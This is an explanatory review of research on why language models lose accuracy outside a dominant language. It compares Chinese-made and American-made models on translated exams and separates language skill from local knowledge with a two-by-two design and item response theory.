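# Why language models lose accuracy outside their dominant language: evidence from Chinese, English and other languages

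## What does it mean for a model to have a dominant language?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen run on these models. People ask them questions in dozens of languages, but the quality of the answers varies by language. A model may get a chemistry problem right in English and wrong in Chinese, or explain a Chinese tax rule properly in Chinese and garble it in English.

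Those two failures point to different explanations. One is that each model has a dominant language, determined by its training text, and performs near its best in that language whatever language a question was first written in. Its accuracy drops when a question is translated into a language it knows less well. The main rival explanation is that models answer a question best in the language it was first written in. Either explanation can account for a single bad answer, so choosing between them depends on how researchers design their tests and on what "language" means in a phrase like "the model's score in Chinese".

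### How one model learns many languages

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a model processes it. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* explains that a token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The ratio differs in other languages because a tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary that includes common strings of characters as single tokens, so it has to split rare strings into several. A University of New Mexico teaching page lists 13 tokens for an English request to buy a train ticket to Tokyo and very different counts for the same request in six other languages. It attributes the differences to which languages were abundant in the training data.

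The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training in stages. In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through the model for weeks or months. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of the connections inside it) to make the token that came next slightly more probable. The model generally uses the same weights to process documents in Chinese, English and every other language. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet follow instructions well.

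After pretraining, developers fine-tune the base model by training it on examples of the behaviour they want, or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Some also do continued pretraining, in which they train a finished base model on a large body of new text, often in one added language. Each stage can have its own balance of languages. For example, a developer can pretrain a model on fifty languages and then fine-tune it mostly on English conversations.

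Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, consist of ordinary tokens, so they are written in some language, but users often don't see them.

Training data contains unequal amounts of each language mainly because the web does, though the size of the imbalance depends on how it is counted. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in mid-August 2026, with Spanish and German at about 6% each. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, instead estimates shares of web pages, with English at about 20% and Chinese at 19%. For the million most visited sites, its figure for Chinese is under 3%. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text a language has online, because some languages of poorer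 countries have hundreds of millions of speakers but little online text, as the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* points out.

The way training text is collected can make the imbalance between languages worse. Several well-known training sets, including Google's C4 and Hugging Face's FineWeb, derive from the web archive of the nonprofit Common Crawl, which acknowledges that English is overrepresented there. One reason may be that, according to Common Crawl's note on one of its crawls, its crawler sends each site a header requesting English content, so a site with English and Chinese versions may return the English one. Software then identifies the language of each page, and it makes mistakes. The errors Common Crawl has published include a Chinese bibliographic reference labeled "Hebrew", which a developer who keeps only pages labeled "Chinese" would lose. Developers then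 filter the text for quality, remove duplicates and decide how much of each language to use. The result is the training mixture, which is the shares of each language, source and quality level in the text. Most developers do not publish it.

### Four languages in one exchange

Suppose a researcher translates a question from a Chinese civil-service exam into English and gives it to a model. The question's origin, meaning the language and place in which it was first written, is Chinese. The query language is English. The model may reason in either language and answer in either, so a score "in English" could refer to the language of the query, the reasoning or the answer.

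The reasoning language is the easiest to overlook. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) inspected the traces of several models on two multilingual tests and found that the models almost always reasoned in English, even when they answered in the language of the question. For *HealMed* (2026), a study of medical questions, researchers read fifteen answers per language from the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-72B. All fifteen Chinese answers, however, had traces mainly in Chinese, and seven of the nine Japanese traces were mainly in Japanese, while the Thai traces often opened in English. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that two models with the same score on Chinese questions may have reached it differently, one by reasoning in Chinese and the other by reasoning in English and then answering in Chinese.

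The language a model reasons in affects its accuracy, even when the language of the question stays the same. *Language Matters* (2025) tested this by supplying the opening words of the model's reasoning, which pushes the model to continue in that language. On the Chinese version of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, four reasoning models averaged 83.1% when their reasoning began in English and 80.2% when it began in Chinese, with the questions in Chinese both times. If the question and reasoning languages change together, a drop in accuracy could come from misreading the question or from reasoning badly afterwards. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) therefore varied the two independently, pairing English problems with reasoning in English or another language, and doing the same for problems in the other language.

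Models do not always answer in the language they are told to use. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested ten fairly small open models in six languages, with every combination of question language and requested answer language. Only 61.4% of the answers they checked by hand were in the requested language, and the models followed requests for English least often, 34% of the time. Larger models may well comply better. The question language affected accuracy far more than the requested answer language on a translated MMLU, but the requested answer language mattered more on short questions about the history, geography and society of particular places.

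None of the four is the same as the network's internal processing. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, decoded the intermediate layers of four open models and found that nouns and verbs often appeared there in English first, even when the model was writing French or Mandarin. This finding does not establish which language a model scores best in.

### Dominance as a matter of scores

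A model's dominant language is the language in which it scores highest on content that belongs to no particular culture. Any other language it can use is a less-dominant language, however many people speak it. Chinese, for example, is less dominant for a model that does best in English. The language gap is the difference in a model's accuracy when the same questions are asked in two languages.

The definition is limited to culture-agnostic questions, such as exam questions in algebra or physics, which require no knowledge of a particular country. On culture-specific questions, which concern the law, history, customs or daily life of a place, a model's score depends on both its command of the language and its access to local facts. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) argues that these two factors can favor different languages, so that a model understands English better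 but retrieves a Chinese fact more easily in Chinese. If the definition allowed culture-specific questions, Chinese could count as "dominant" merely because the test was about China.

A model's dominant language is usually also the largest language in its training data. Defining it that way would be simpler, but developers keep most of the language shares secret, and performance does not always follow them. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on short comprehension problems in twelve languages. (A typical problem states that John deceived Mary and that Lucy was deceived by Mary, then asks whether Mary deceived Lucy.) None of the models did best in English, the presumed default. GPT-4o did best in Spanish, with 94% against 82% in English. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese-made model,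 reached 93% in Italian, 75% in English and 73% in Chinese, which put Chinese tenth of the twelve. DeepSeek is very unlikely to have trained its model on more Italian than Chinese.

Something other than the amount of training data must affect accuracy. In all three models, accuracy was higher in languages whose vocabulary is closer to Spanish. This suggests that training on one language may improve accuracy in related ones, though twelve languages is a small sample. Tokenizers, text quality and the language of fine-tuning may also matter. Another kind of measurement also shows that a language can be a training focus without being dominant. *I play of the cello* (2026) measures how strongly models prefer a language's native sentence patterns over patterns carried over from another language. Models with a training focus on a language other than English preferred native patterns more strongly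 in that language than in other non-English languages, but not necessarily more strongly than in English.

The results for DeepSeek-V3 also show a weakness in the definition, since a model's dominant language may depend on the test. Judged by the comprehension test alone, DeepSeek-V3's dominant language is Italian, but it might well be different on a mathematics exam. Dominance is a useful idea only if the same language usually scores highest across many different tests.

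"Near peak" is also relative. A model is near peak in a language when its score is close to its best score on the same questions in any language tested. DeepSeek-V3 was near peak in Spanish, at 91%, but far from it in English. A weak model that scores 40% in every language is near peak in all of them. The peak also depends on which languages the researchers included. Without Italian and Spanish, DeepSeek-V3's best score would have been 90%, in Russian.

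### A two-by-two test

A researcher needs questions from both places to compare the two accounts. The researcher can take one set that people wrote in English and one that people wrote in Chinese, translate each into the other language, and give all four versions to the same model. In the labels below, the first letter gives the question's origin and the second gives the query language.

| | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
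|---|---|---|
| English origin | EE | EC |
| Chinese origin | CE | CC |

Two quantities follow. The language effect is the mean of the two differences within each origin:

Language effect = ½ × [(EE − EC) + (CE − CC)]

It is positive when the model does better in English and negative when it does better in Chinese. The home-language effect is the mean of the cells where origin and query match, minus the mean of the cells where they do not:

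Home-language effect = ½ × (EE + CC) − ½ × (EC + CE)

General skill in a language cancels out in the second formula. If a model is eight points worse at everything in Chinese, CC (a matched cell) and EC (a mismatched cell) fall by the same amount. Statisticians have long used this layout. In Purdue University's course notes, *Two-Level (2k) Factorial Designs*, the first quantity is the average effect of a factor and the second is the interaction between two factors.

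Two invented models, with scores in per cent, show how the formulas work.

| Invented example | EE | EC | CE | CC | Language effect | Home-language effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 72 | 78 | 70 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 72 | 72 | 80 | 0 | 8 |

Model A scores eight points lower in Chinese than in English on both the English questions (80 − 72) and the Chinese questions (78 − 70), so its language effect is 8. Its matched and mismatched cells both average 75, so its home-language effect is 0. The dominant-language account predicts this pattern for a model whose dominant language is English. For a model whose dominant language is Chinese, it predicts the same gap in the opposite direction, a language effect of −8. Model B scores eight points higher in English on the English questions and eight points lower in English on the Chinese questions. Its language effect is therefore 0 and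 its home-language effect is 8, as the rival account predicts. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls this second pattern "Cultural-Linguistic Synergy".

The English-origin scores are identical in A and B. The gap on these questions is always the sum of the language effect and the home-language effect, so anyone who tests only English-origin questions sees the score fall from 80 to 72 and cannot tell which kind of model produced the drop. On Chinese-origin questions, the gap is the language effect minus the home-language effect. Ying and colleagues note that researchers mostly evaluate models in other languages by translating English tests, which means much of the available evidence covers only English-origin questions. Real models can show both effects at once. If each effect were 4 points, the gap would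 be 8 points on English-origin questions and zero on Chinese-origin ones.

The design is vulnerable to bad translation because the mismatched cells, and only those, contain translated questions. If translation in either direction lowers accuracy by three points, the home-language effect rises by three points and the language effect does not change. A result like B therefore needs a check on the translations before it counts as evidence for the rival account. Bad translation is less likely to produce a result like A, unless the translations into Chinese are much worse than those into English.

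Comparisons down a column are also unreliable because the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. Ying and colleagues built both sets from shared templates, asking, for example, when children start preschool in the United States and then in another country, and still found large differences in scores. Asked in Spanish, the small model Llama-3-8B scored 74.5 on questions about the United States and 58.9 on questions about Spain. Both scores are in Spanish, so the gap is little evidence of how well the model handles the language. Both formulas avoid the problem by subtracting within each set first, although an eight-point drop from 95% is not quite equivalent to one from 60%. Zhang and colleagues use a statistical model to put different question sets on one scale.

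Published studies also divide the questions in different ways. Ying and colleagues sort them by the culture they are about, while Zhang and colleagues compare culture-specific questions with culture-agnostic ones. Origin is a broader category, since a geometry problem from a Chinese school exam has a Chinese origin but no content specific to China. The dominant-language account makes the same prediction for that problem as for one about Chinese inheritance law. The rival account is much more plausible for the inheritance law problem than for the geometry problem, because the relevant legal facts may appear mostly in Chinese text.

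## How do Chinese and English compare in Chinese-made and American-made models?

Three studies come close to the two-by-two test because they translate questions both into and out of English. Their results all tend to support the rival account, in which models do best in the language a question was originally written in. But these studies include few Chinese-made models. Most of the evidence on Chinese-made models comes from simpler tests, in which researchers translate Chinese exam questions into English but don't translate English ones into Chinese.

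### Questions translated in both directions

Ying and colleagues asked 500 everyday questions about China and 500 about the United States, each in both Chinese and English. The English versions of the questions about China came from an existing dataset, and GPT-4o translated the questions about the United States into Chinese. Averaged over eight models, scores on the questions about China were 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English. Scores on the questions about the United States were higher in English, so the overall pattern matches invented model B. The home-language effect is half the sum of these two advantages, so it averaged more than 4.4 points.

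Only one of the eight models, the small Qwen2.5-7B, came from China. The questions also concern local habits, such as which sports team is most popular, so the result is weak evidence about how models perform in physics or algebra.

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), a larger dataset from Meta, has better translations. Native speakers of 31 languages wrote 500 questions per language about locally known topics. Paid human translators then translated the English questions into the other languages, and the non-English questions into English. Hupkes and Bogoychev call the gain from asking a local question in its own language rather than in English the "mother tongue effect". For Chinese questions, this would be CC − CE in the two-by-two table.

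Averaged over the 30 languages other than English, the gain was 6.4 points for Llama 3.1 405B, 6.1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.1 for GPT-4o. For the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, it was 2.5 points, with a margin of error of 2.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain was much larger, at 24.2 points, but part of it may come from a flaw in the scoring. An answer counted only if it matched the reference word for word, and chat models departed from the requested format most often in English. The chat version of Qwen2.5 72B answered only 2.5% of the questions correctly, so its language gap means very little. The effect in Chinese alone could be larger or smaller than these averages.

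The oldest of the three studies is the hardest to reconcile with the dominant-language account, because its Chinese questions need little local knowledge. *P-MMEVAL* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues at Alibaba, 2024) combines tests of mathematics, programming, commonsense and other skills in ten languages. Most of the tests were originally written in English, and models did best on them in English, then in Spanish and Portuguese, with Chinese in the middle. One test, of logic problems, was originally written in Chinese. Models did best on it in Chinese and second best in English, while Portuguese fell to the middle.

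The same reversal appears in another of the study's measures, the share of questions a model answers correctly in English that it also answers correctly in a second language. Chinese often had the highest share of any second language on the logic problems, but not on the English-origin tests.

The comparison uses 80 questions in Chinese, so a single answer moves a score by 1.25 points. Bad translation could also produce the pattern. Professional translators reviewed GPT-4o's drafts and changed about a quarter of the Chinese versions in the instruction-following test. *P-MMEVAL* suggests that translation may make questions harder in languages very different from the original. For these reasons, the paper offers some evidence, though not strong, of a home-language effect on questions that don't depend on local knowledge.

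### Chinese exams put into English

Studies using Chinese professional exams have larger question sets and test newer models, but they translate questions only from Chinese into English. If a model still does better in English, its English must be strong enough to outweigh any advantage from seeing the questions in their original language. If it does better in Chinese, the result is ambiguous, because either stronger Chinese or that advantage could explain it.

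Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge localization is associated with higher performance of domestic large language models*, used 562 practice questions for an exam that Chinese radiation oncologists take for promotion. One senior specialist translated the questions and another checked them. *Benchmarking large language models on a Chinese radiation oncology technology examination-preparation question set* covers 1,053 questions from a related field. *Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models* tests GPT-4o on 600 medical licensing questions. *From algorithms to operating room* tests two older OpenAI models on an anaesthesiology exam.

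| Chinese exam | Model | Asked in Chinese (%) | Asked in English (%) | English minus Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | Qwen 3 Max | 86.3 | 83.3 | −3.0 |
| Radiation oncology | DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.2 | 80.8 | −4.4 |
| Radiation oncology | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.6 | 82.2 | −0.4 |
| Radiation oncology | GPT-5 | 75.1 | 76.2 | +1.1 |
| Radiation oncology technology | DeepSeek, expert mode | 99.8 | 76.9 | −22.9 |
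| Radiation oncology technology | DeepSeek, fast mode | 98.4 | 66.5 | −31.9 |
| Radiation oncology technology | GPT-5.4 | 66.1 | 61.5 | −4.6 |
| Radiation oncology technology | GPT-4o | 56.7 | 62.6 | +5.9 |
| Medical licensing | GPT-4o | 75.3 | 83.5 | +8.2 |
| Anaesthesiology | GPT-4 | 68.4 | 69.5 | +1.1 |
| Anaesthesiology | GPT-3.5 | 53.2 | 54.5 | +1.3 |

All four Chinese-made entries score lower when the questions are translated into English. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the drop is statistically significant for DeepSeek but not for Qwen. Results for the American models are mixed. GPT-4o gains 6 to 8 points from translation into English, as expected of an English-dominant model. Scores for GPT-5 and Gemini barely change, and GPT-5.4 does worse in English.

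The two largest drops probably have little to do with language skill. DeepSeek's expert mode scored 99.8% in Chinese, missing about two of 1,053 questions, but missed more than 240 in English. It still led the other three models in English, so weak English does not explain a drop this large. A likelier explanation is that its training data included the exam questions with their answers. A model may recognise a memorised question by its wording, and translation would remove that advantage. There is weaker reason to suspect the same of the other exams. Zhou and colleagues searched online for their questions and found no direct matches, but they also describe the questions as publicly available mock exam material.

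Comparing the two OpenAI models on the same 1,053 questions is more useful, because any flaw in the translation affects both. GPT-5.4 scored 9.4 points higher than GPT-4o in Chinese and 1.1 points lower in English, so its apparent advantage in Chinese comes mainly from improvement on the Chinese version. Perhaps newer American models were trained on more Chinese medical text, or on these questions.

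Translation does not remove the lead that Chinese-made models have on these exams. Qwen 3 Max still beat GPT-5 by about seven points on the radiation oncology questions in English. Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5's 140 wrong answers in Chinese, 76 of which had explanations clear enough to classify. In 49 of the 76, the model had relied on foreign statistics or international treatment guidelines that conflict with the Chinese ones. For example, it recommended 40 to 45 gray of radiation after surgery for seminoma, a testicular cancer, but the exam's correct answer was 20 to 30. A model that relies on the wrong guideline will get such a question wrong in any language, so the gap between Qwen and GPT-5 on a Chinese exam is mostly not due to language.

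A model can also score about the same in two languages even when many of its answers are right in only one of them. On the anaesthesiology exam, GPT-4's scores in English and Chinese were within about a point of each other, but it got 12.0% of the questions right only in English and 10.9% right only in Chinese. Together, these make up nearly a quarter of the questions. Some of those answers would also have changed if the researchers had asked the same question twice in one language.

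Two other one-way studies favour the original language. In *Psychological Counseling Ability of Large Language Models* (2025), five older Chinese and American models together did significantly better on a set of counselling questions in Chinese than in English. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) found that models generally answered questions about facts tied to a particular language's culture better in the original language than in GPT-4o's English translation.

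### English questions put into Chinese

English-dominant models have recently shown only small gaps between English and Chinese, even on questions first written in English, where the gap should be largest. *BrainBench* (2026) tests commonsense reasoning with the same questions in both languages. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 66.6% in English and 64.0% in Chinese. GPT-5.4 with extended thinking had the largest drop, 8.3 points.

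Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, scored higher in Chinese (83.3%) than in English (77.3%). Its Chinese score was the highest of any model in either language. English dominance and a home-language effect would both predict a higher score in English. Chance is one possible explanation. Another is that some trick questions depend on a misleading English phrase, which a translator can easily make less misleading.

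*Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* found even less difference between the languages. Eleven models answered 150 yes-or-no questions in each language and got 95.3% right in English and 93.8% in Chinese. No single model's accuracy differed significantly between the languages after correction for multiple comparisons. This is reassuring for simple health questions, but scores this high leave very little room for a gap to appear, so the study doesn't show whether harder questions would produce one.

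The main evidence on how Chinese-made models handle questions first written in English is still *P-MMEVAL*. Chinese is the second-largest language in the Qwen models' pretraining data, after English, yet their Chinese scores ranked only in the middle of the ten languages, behind Spanish and Portuguese. Since most of the tests were first written in English, the models may be weak in Chinese, the tests may favor English and related languages, or both.

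### A Japanese exam in three languages

Questions from a third country avoid some of this ambiguity, because they were originally written in neither Chinese nor English. *CoT-X* (2025), a paper mainly about shortening the reasoning that one model passes to another, tested eight Chinese-made models in Japanese, Chinese and English on 7,501 multiple-choice questions from Japanese medical licensing exams.

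Average scores were highest in Chinese, at 55.3%, followed by English at 51.4% and Japanese at 51.2%. The largest Qwen model, Qwen3-32B, scored 82.3% in Chinese, 80.4% in Japanese and 78.3% in English. These results fit the dominant-language account, which predicts that a Chinese-dominant model will score highest in Chinese. The rival account predicts the highest score in Japanese. Translation errors should also have favoured Japanese, because only the Japanese version had none.

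The averages are limited evidence, partly because they include very weak models. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 19.5% in Chinese and 13.9% in Japanese on five-option questions, where guessing gives 20%. The paper describes this as a 40% relative improvement for Chinese, but both scores are below chance, and the gap may only reflect how often the model failed to give a usable answer. The 32-billion-parameter models are more informative. The paper reports differences between languages of less than 3% at that size, although Qwen3-32B's Chinese and English scores are four points apart.

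All eight models are also based on Qwen, since DeepSeek made its R1 models of these sizes by fine-tuning Qwen models. The comparison included no American model. Chinese and Japanese share many written characters and medical terms, so a Japanese exam may lose less when translated into Chinese than into English. If GPT-5 had also done best in Chinese, the translated questions would explain the result, whereas if it had done best in English, the case for Chinese dominance in Qwen would be much stronger.

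The paper's explanation is that Chinese characters pack more meaning into each token. That may help small models, but it does not explain why Japanese, which uses many of the same characters, came last on average.

### Which language is dominant in Chinese-made models?

Culture-agnostic questions determine which language counts as dominant, and on these the evidence for Chinese is weak. Zhang and colleagues found in *The Masked Advantage* that even Chinese-made models did better on such questions in English than in Chinese. On the comprehension problems described earlier, DeepSeek-V3 scored about the same in both languages. The main result favoring Chinese comes from the Japanese exam, but medical questions are only partly free of local content.

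Another approach is to keep the question fixed and change the language of the reasoning. In *HellaSwag-Pro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave open models from 2024 and earlier reworded commonsense questions, some in Chinese and some in English. They showed the models three worked examples, then told them to reason in one language or the other.

| Models | Language of the questions | Accuracy when reasoning in Chinese (%) | Accuracy when reasoning in English (%) |
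|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made | Chinese | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| Chinese-made | English | 63.7 | 63.1 |
| Western | Chinese | 51.9 | 67.6 |
| Western | English | 47.2 | 60.4 |

The Western models, from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral, lost 13 to 16 points when they had to reason in Chinese. They lost points on both Chinese and English questions, so matching the question's language did not help. This is pattern A, for the language of reasoning. The Chinese-made models did almost equally well reasoning in either language, which suggests that neither language is dominant in them.

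Part of the Western models' loss of accuracy when reasoning in Chinese may come from failing to follow instructions. Without worked examples, they scored 23.9% on the Chinese questions and 18.3% on the English ones when reasoning in Chinese, below the 25% expected from guessing. Models that reason poorly but always choose an option should not do worse than guessing. The Chinese-made models, also without worked examples, scored lower on the English questions when reasoning in Chinese (34.9%) than when reasoning in English (42.4%).

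Translation is a different kind of test, because the model has to understand one language and write well in the other. *DiscoX* (2025) tests the translation of long specialist texts between Chinese and English. Models consistently scored higher when translating into English. The difference was 34.8 points for DeepSeek-V3 but only 7.2 for Doubao-1.6-T, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. A model that writes better in Chinese than in English should score higher when translating into Chinese, so at first sight DeepSeek-V3 looks strongly English-dominant.

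But GPT-4o's gap was about the same size as DeepSeek-V3's, which suggests that much of the gap comes from the task. The two directions use different texts, and specialist English may be harder to translate into Chinese, or the scoring may be stricter. The paper mentions the greater supply of good English training text, designs centred on English, and features of Chinese such as its reliance on context.

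Human ratings of everyday translations show a much smaller gap between the two directions. In the *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, people rated translations of texts such as emails, food orders and shopping conversations. A later version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 3.25 into English and 3.20 into Chinese, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost exactly even. Most of the other systems did better into English. DeepSeek's large gap in *DiscoX* may therefore be limited to specialist writing, or the newer version may have improved.

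### Why two different tests cannot measure a language gap

Developers often report a model's score on SimpleQA, an English set of short factual questions, next to its score on Chinese SimpleQA. Chinese SimpleQA is a separate set of questions, not a translation, so the two scores can differ because of the difficulty of the questions and the facts they ask about, as well as the language. A model could therefore score 30 points higher on the Chinese set even if it understands English better.

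Scores can be much lower in Chinese than in English on medical exams. According to *OpenMedEval*, DeepSeek-R1-70B scored 95.5% on the American licensing exam and 81.5% on Chinese medical exams, while Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 95.0% and 52.0%. The Chinese exams may be harder or have more disputed answers, so DeepSeek's 14-point drop does not show that it is English-dominant. Comparing the two models is more informative because both took the same exams. Llama's drop was 29 points larger, which could be due to ignorance of Chinese medical rules as easily as poor Chinese.

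DeepSeek built R1-70B by fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models, so the model with the better Chinese result had an American base. Pretraining in China therefore cannot explain the whole difference.

The original commonsense questions in *HellaSwag-Pro*, before any rewording, allow the same kind of comparison across more models. The Chinese set is not a translation of the English one. Averaging the published scores of the open models in each group gives the following:

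| Open models | Chinese question set (%) | English question set (%) | Chinese minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made | 67.5 | 65.0 | +2.5 |
| Western | 63.3 | 68.1 | −4.7 |

The Chinese-made models have a relative advantage of 7.2 points on the Chinese set, found by subtracting one difference in the last column from the other. Neither difference is itself a language gap. The subtraction cancels any difference in question difficulty that is the same for both groups, but the advantage still reflects both language skill and familiarity with Chinese life, which the team deliberately wrote into the questions. It may also include bias from how the set was made, since the team used Qwen-Max, an Alibaba model, to draft the questions and tested other Qwen models.

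The relative advantage also shrinks to about one point when the models answer the reworded versions directly, without written reasoning. Both groups then score roughly seven points higher on the Chinese set than on the English one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored ten points higher on the original Chinese questions than on the English ones, but that alone doesn't show that its dominant language is Chinese. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) similarly cautions against drawing conclusions from a comparison between a translated Chinese test and a native one, because the subjects of the two tests differ too much.

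### What the evidence supports for each group

There is good evidence that English is dominant in Western models up to about 2024. GPT-4o did better in English even on Chinese medical questions, where any home advantage would have favoured Chinese, and the open models from Meta, Google and Mistral reasoned much better in English about both Chinese and Western questions. Newer American models fit this pattern less well. On Chinese exams, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well in both languages, and GPT-5.4 did better in Chinese. Claude Opus 4.6 did better in Chinese on questions originally written in English. If these newer models still have a dominant language, its advantage is small enough that the choice of test can reverse it.

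Chinese-made models appear to be roughly equal in Chinese and English, with a modest advantage in whichever language a question comes from. This fits more of the results than dominance by either language does. The models do better in Chinese on Chinese exams, but memorised questions or a home-language effect could explain that. They do better in English on culture-agnostic questions, and the language of reasoning made almost no difference on the commonsense questions. The Japanese exam is the best evidence that Chinese is dominant, but that evidence comes from one family of models.

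Giving the Japanese exam to American models would be an easy way to test this further. A better test would be to give current Chinese and American models several hundred new questions from each of the two countries, with every question in both Chinese and English. The questions should be unpublished so that no model could have memorised them.

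## Does the dominant language still win on questions about a particular place?

Several studies find that models usually answer questions about China better in Chinese, though some of the same models do better on general questions in English. For languages that models handle poorly, models are often still more accurate in English, even on questions about the places where people speak those languages. Two large studies whose questions were first written in English found little or no benefit from using the local language.

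Questions about a particular place are the hardest test of the claim that models answer best in their dominant language, because the training data may contain the relevant facts mostly or only in the local language.

### Separating language skill from local knowledge

Suppose a model scores 60% on questions about Nepal in English and 55% in Nepali. English may give it better access to facts about Nepal, but the model may also read Nepali badly, which would lower its Nepali score on every subject. If its score on general questions is 30 points lower in Nepali than in English, compared with only five points on questions about Nepal, then something about asking in Nepali is helping with the questions about Nepal.

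Zhang and colleagues measured this hidden help in *The Masked Advantage* (June 2026). They tested 79 models in 13 languages besides English: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Dutch, French, Greek, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Nepali, Persian, Polish and Telugu. For each language they used two sets of multiple-choice questions. The general set had 2,058 culture-agnostic questions from Global-MMLU, a translated version of the MMLU exam. The local set came from exams and other sources in the local language and ranged from 1,000 questions for Chinese to 73 for Japanese.

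Claude Sonnet 4 translated the local questions into English. Native speakers then checked them and removed any that had a flawed translation or didn't really require local knowledge. The models answered both sets of questions in both languages.

### Ability, difficulty and the three gaps

The two sets differ in difficulty, so a ten-point gap on one may not mean the same as a ten-point gap on the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method that test designers use to estimate how able each candidate is and how hard each question is at the same time. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two:

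P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. One more unit of ability raises it to 73%, and one less lowers it to 27%. The same drop in percentage points means a larger drop in ability when accuracy is near 100% than when it is near 50%. On questions of equal difficulty, a fall from 95% to 87% is about 1.04 units, while a fall from 60% to 52% is about 0.33.

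Each question keeps one difficulty in both languages. Each model, however, gets a separate ability for every combination of question set and query language. A fitting program adjusts all these numbers until the predicted chances match the recorded right and wrong answers as closely as possible. Three quantities follow:

GlobalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on general questions

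LocalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on local questions

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

For Chinese, the average GlobalGap was −0.44 and the average LocalGap was +0.48, so the KnowledgeGap is 0.48 − (−0.44) = 0.92. At these averages, a model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English would have a 39% chance in Chinese if the question is general and a 62% chance if it is about China.

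In the notation of the two-by-two table, the KnowledgeGap equals (CC − CE) − (EC − EE). This is twice the home-language effect, measured in units of ability instead of percentage points. However, the English-origin questions here are general, not about the United States or Britain.

### English wins on general questions, Chinese on Chinese ones

The GlobalGap averaged −0.79 across the models and languages in the main comparison. It was never positive, so no model did better in a local language than in English on the general questions. The average LocalGap was clearly positive for Chinese and French (+0.42) but near zero or negative for most other languages. The KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of cases.

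| Language and models | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, all models | −0.44 | +0.48 | +0.92 |
| Chinese, Chinese-made models | −0.37 | +1.07 | +1.44 |
| Chinese, other models | −0.46 | +0.28 | +0.74 |
| Telugu and Nepali, all models | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |

(The GlobalGap figures for the two groups of models follow from the other two columns.)

In Telugu and Nepali, weak language skill can hide a model's better access to local knowledge. When a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly in English, its chance in the local language is about 23% on a general question and 43% on a local one. English still leads on local questions, but the KnowledgeGap for these two languages is about as large as for Chinese, so that lead does not by itself show that models hold their knowledge of Nepal in English. Chinese beats English in the raw scores on local questions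 because models read Chinese better than Telugu or Nepali, so weak language skill offsets less of the advantage.

If this explanation is right, the local language's advantage should be clearer in models with better language skill. Two of the paper's other results fit this. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had some of the smallest losses on general questions, answered most local questions better in the local language. Five models trained further in Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic also all did better in that language than in English on local questions, although they still did better in English on general ones. Their KnowledgeGap was above the average of general-purpose models for Greek and Polish and slightly below it for Persian and Arabic, where the extra training seems to have improved language skill more than local knowledge.

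In the table, Chinese-made models lose almost as much in Chinese on general questions as other models do (−0.37 against −0.46), so English is their dominant language by the definition based on culture-agnostic questions. They differ from other models on questions about China, where they do much better in Chinese. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model performs best in its dominant language wherever a question comes from.

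This reading assumes that English has no home advantage on the general questions. But those questions were originally in English, and the logic problems in *P-MMEVAL* gave some sign that models do better in the original language even when a question needs no local knowledge. If the home advantage is equally large on both sets, the gap in general skill is the average of GlobalGap and LocalGap. That average is +0.35 in favour of Chinese for Chinese-made models and −0.09, almost even, for other models. Chinese-made models could therefore be English-dominant or Chinese-dominant, depending on an assumption that the study did not test, though the home-language effect is large in both cases.

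The comparison is also limited by its small Chinese-made group, which has only six models. The open models chose among answer options without writing out any reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length. General exam questions may also require more careful reading than questions about local facts. If so, the GlobalGap overstates how much weak language skill lowers accuracy on local questions, and the KnowledgeGap is too large.

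### Does translation leave a question equally hard?

It is a strong assumption that each question is equally difficult in both languages. If translation makes a question harder, the effect can only show up as a lower ability score in the target language, so a bad translation looks like weak language skill.

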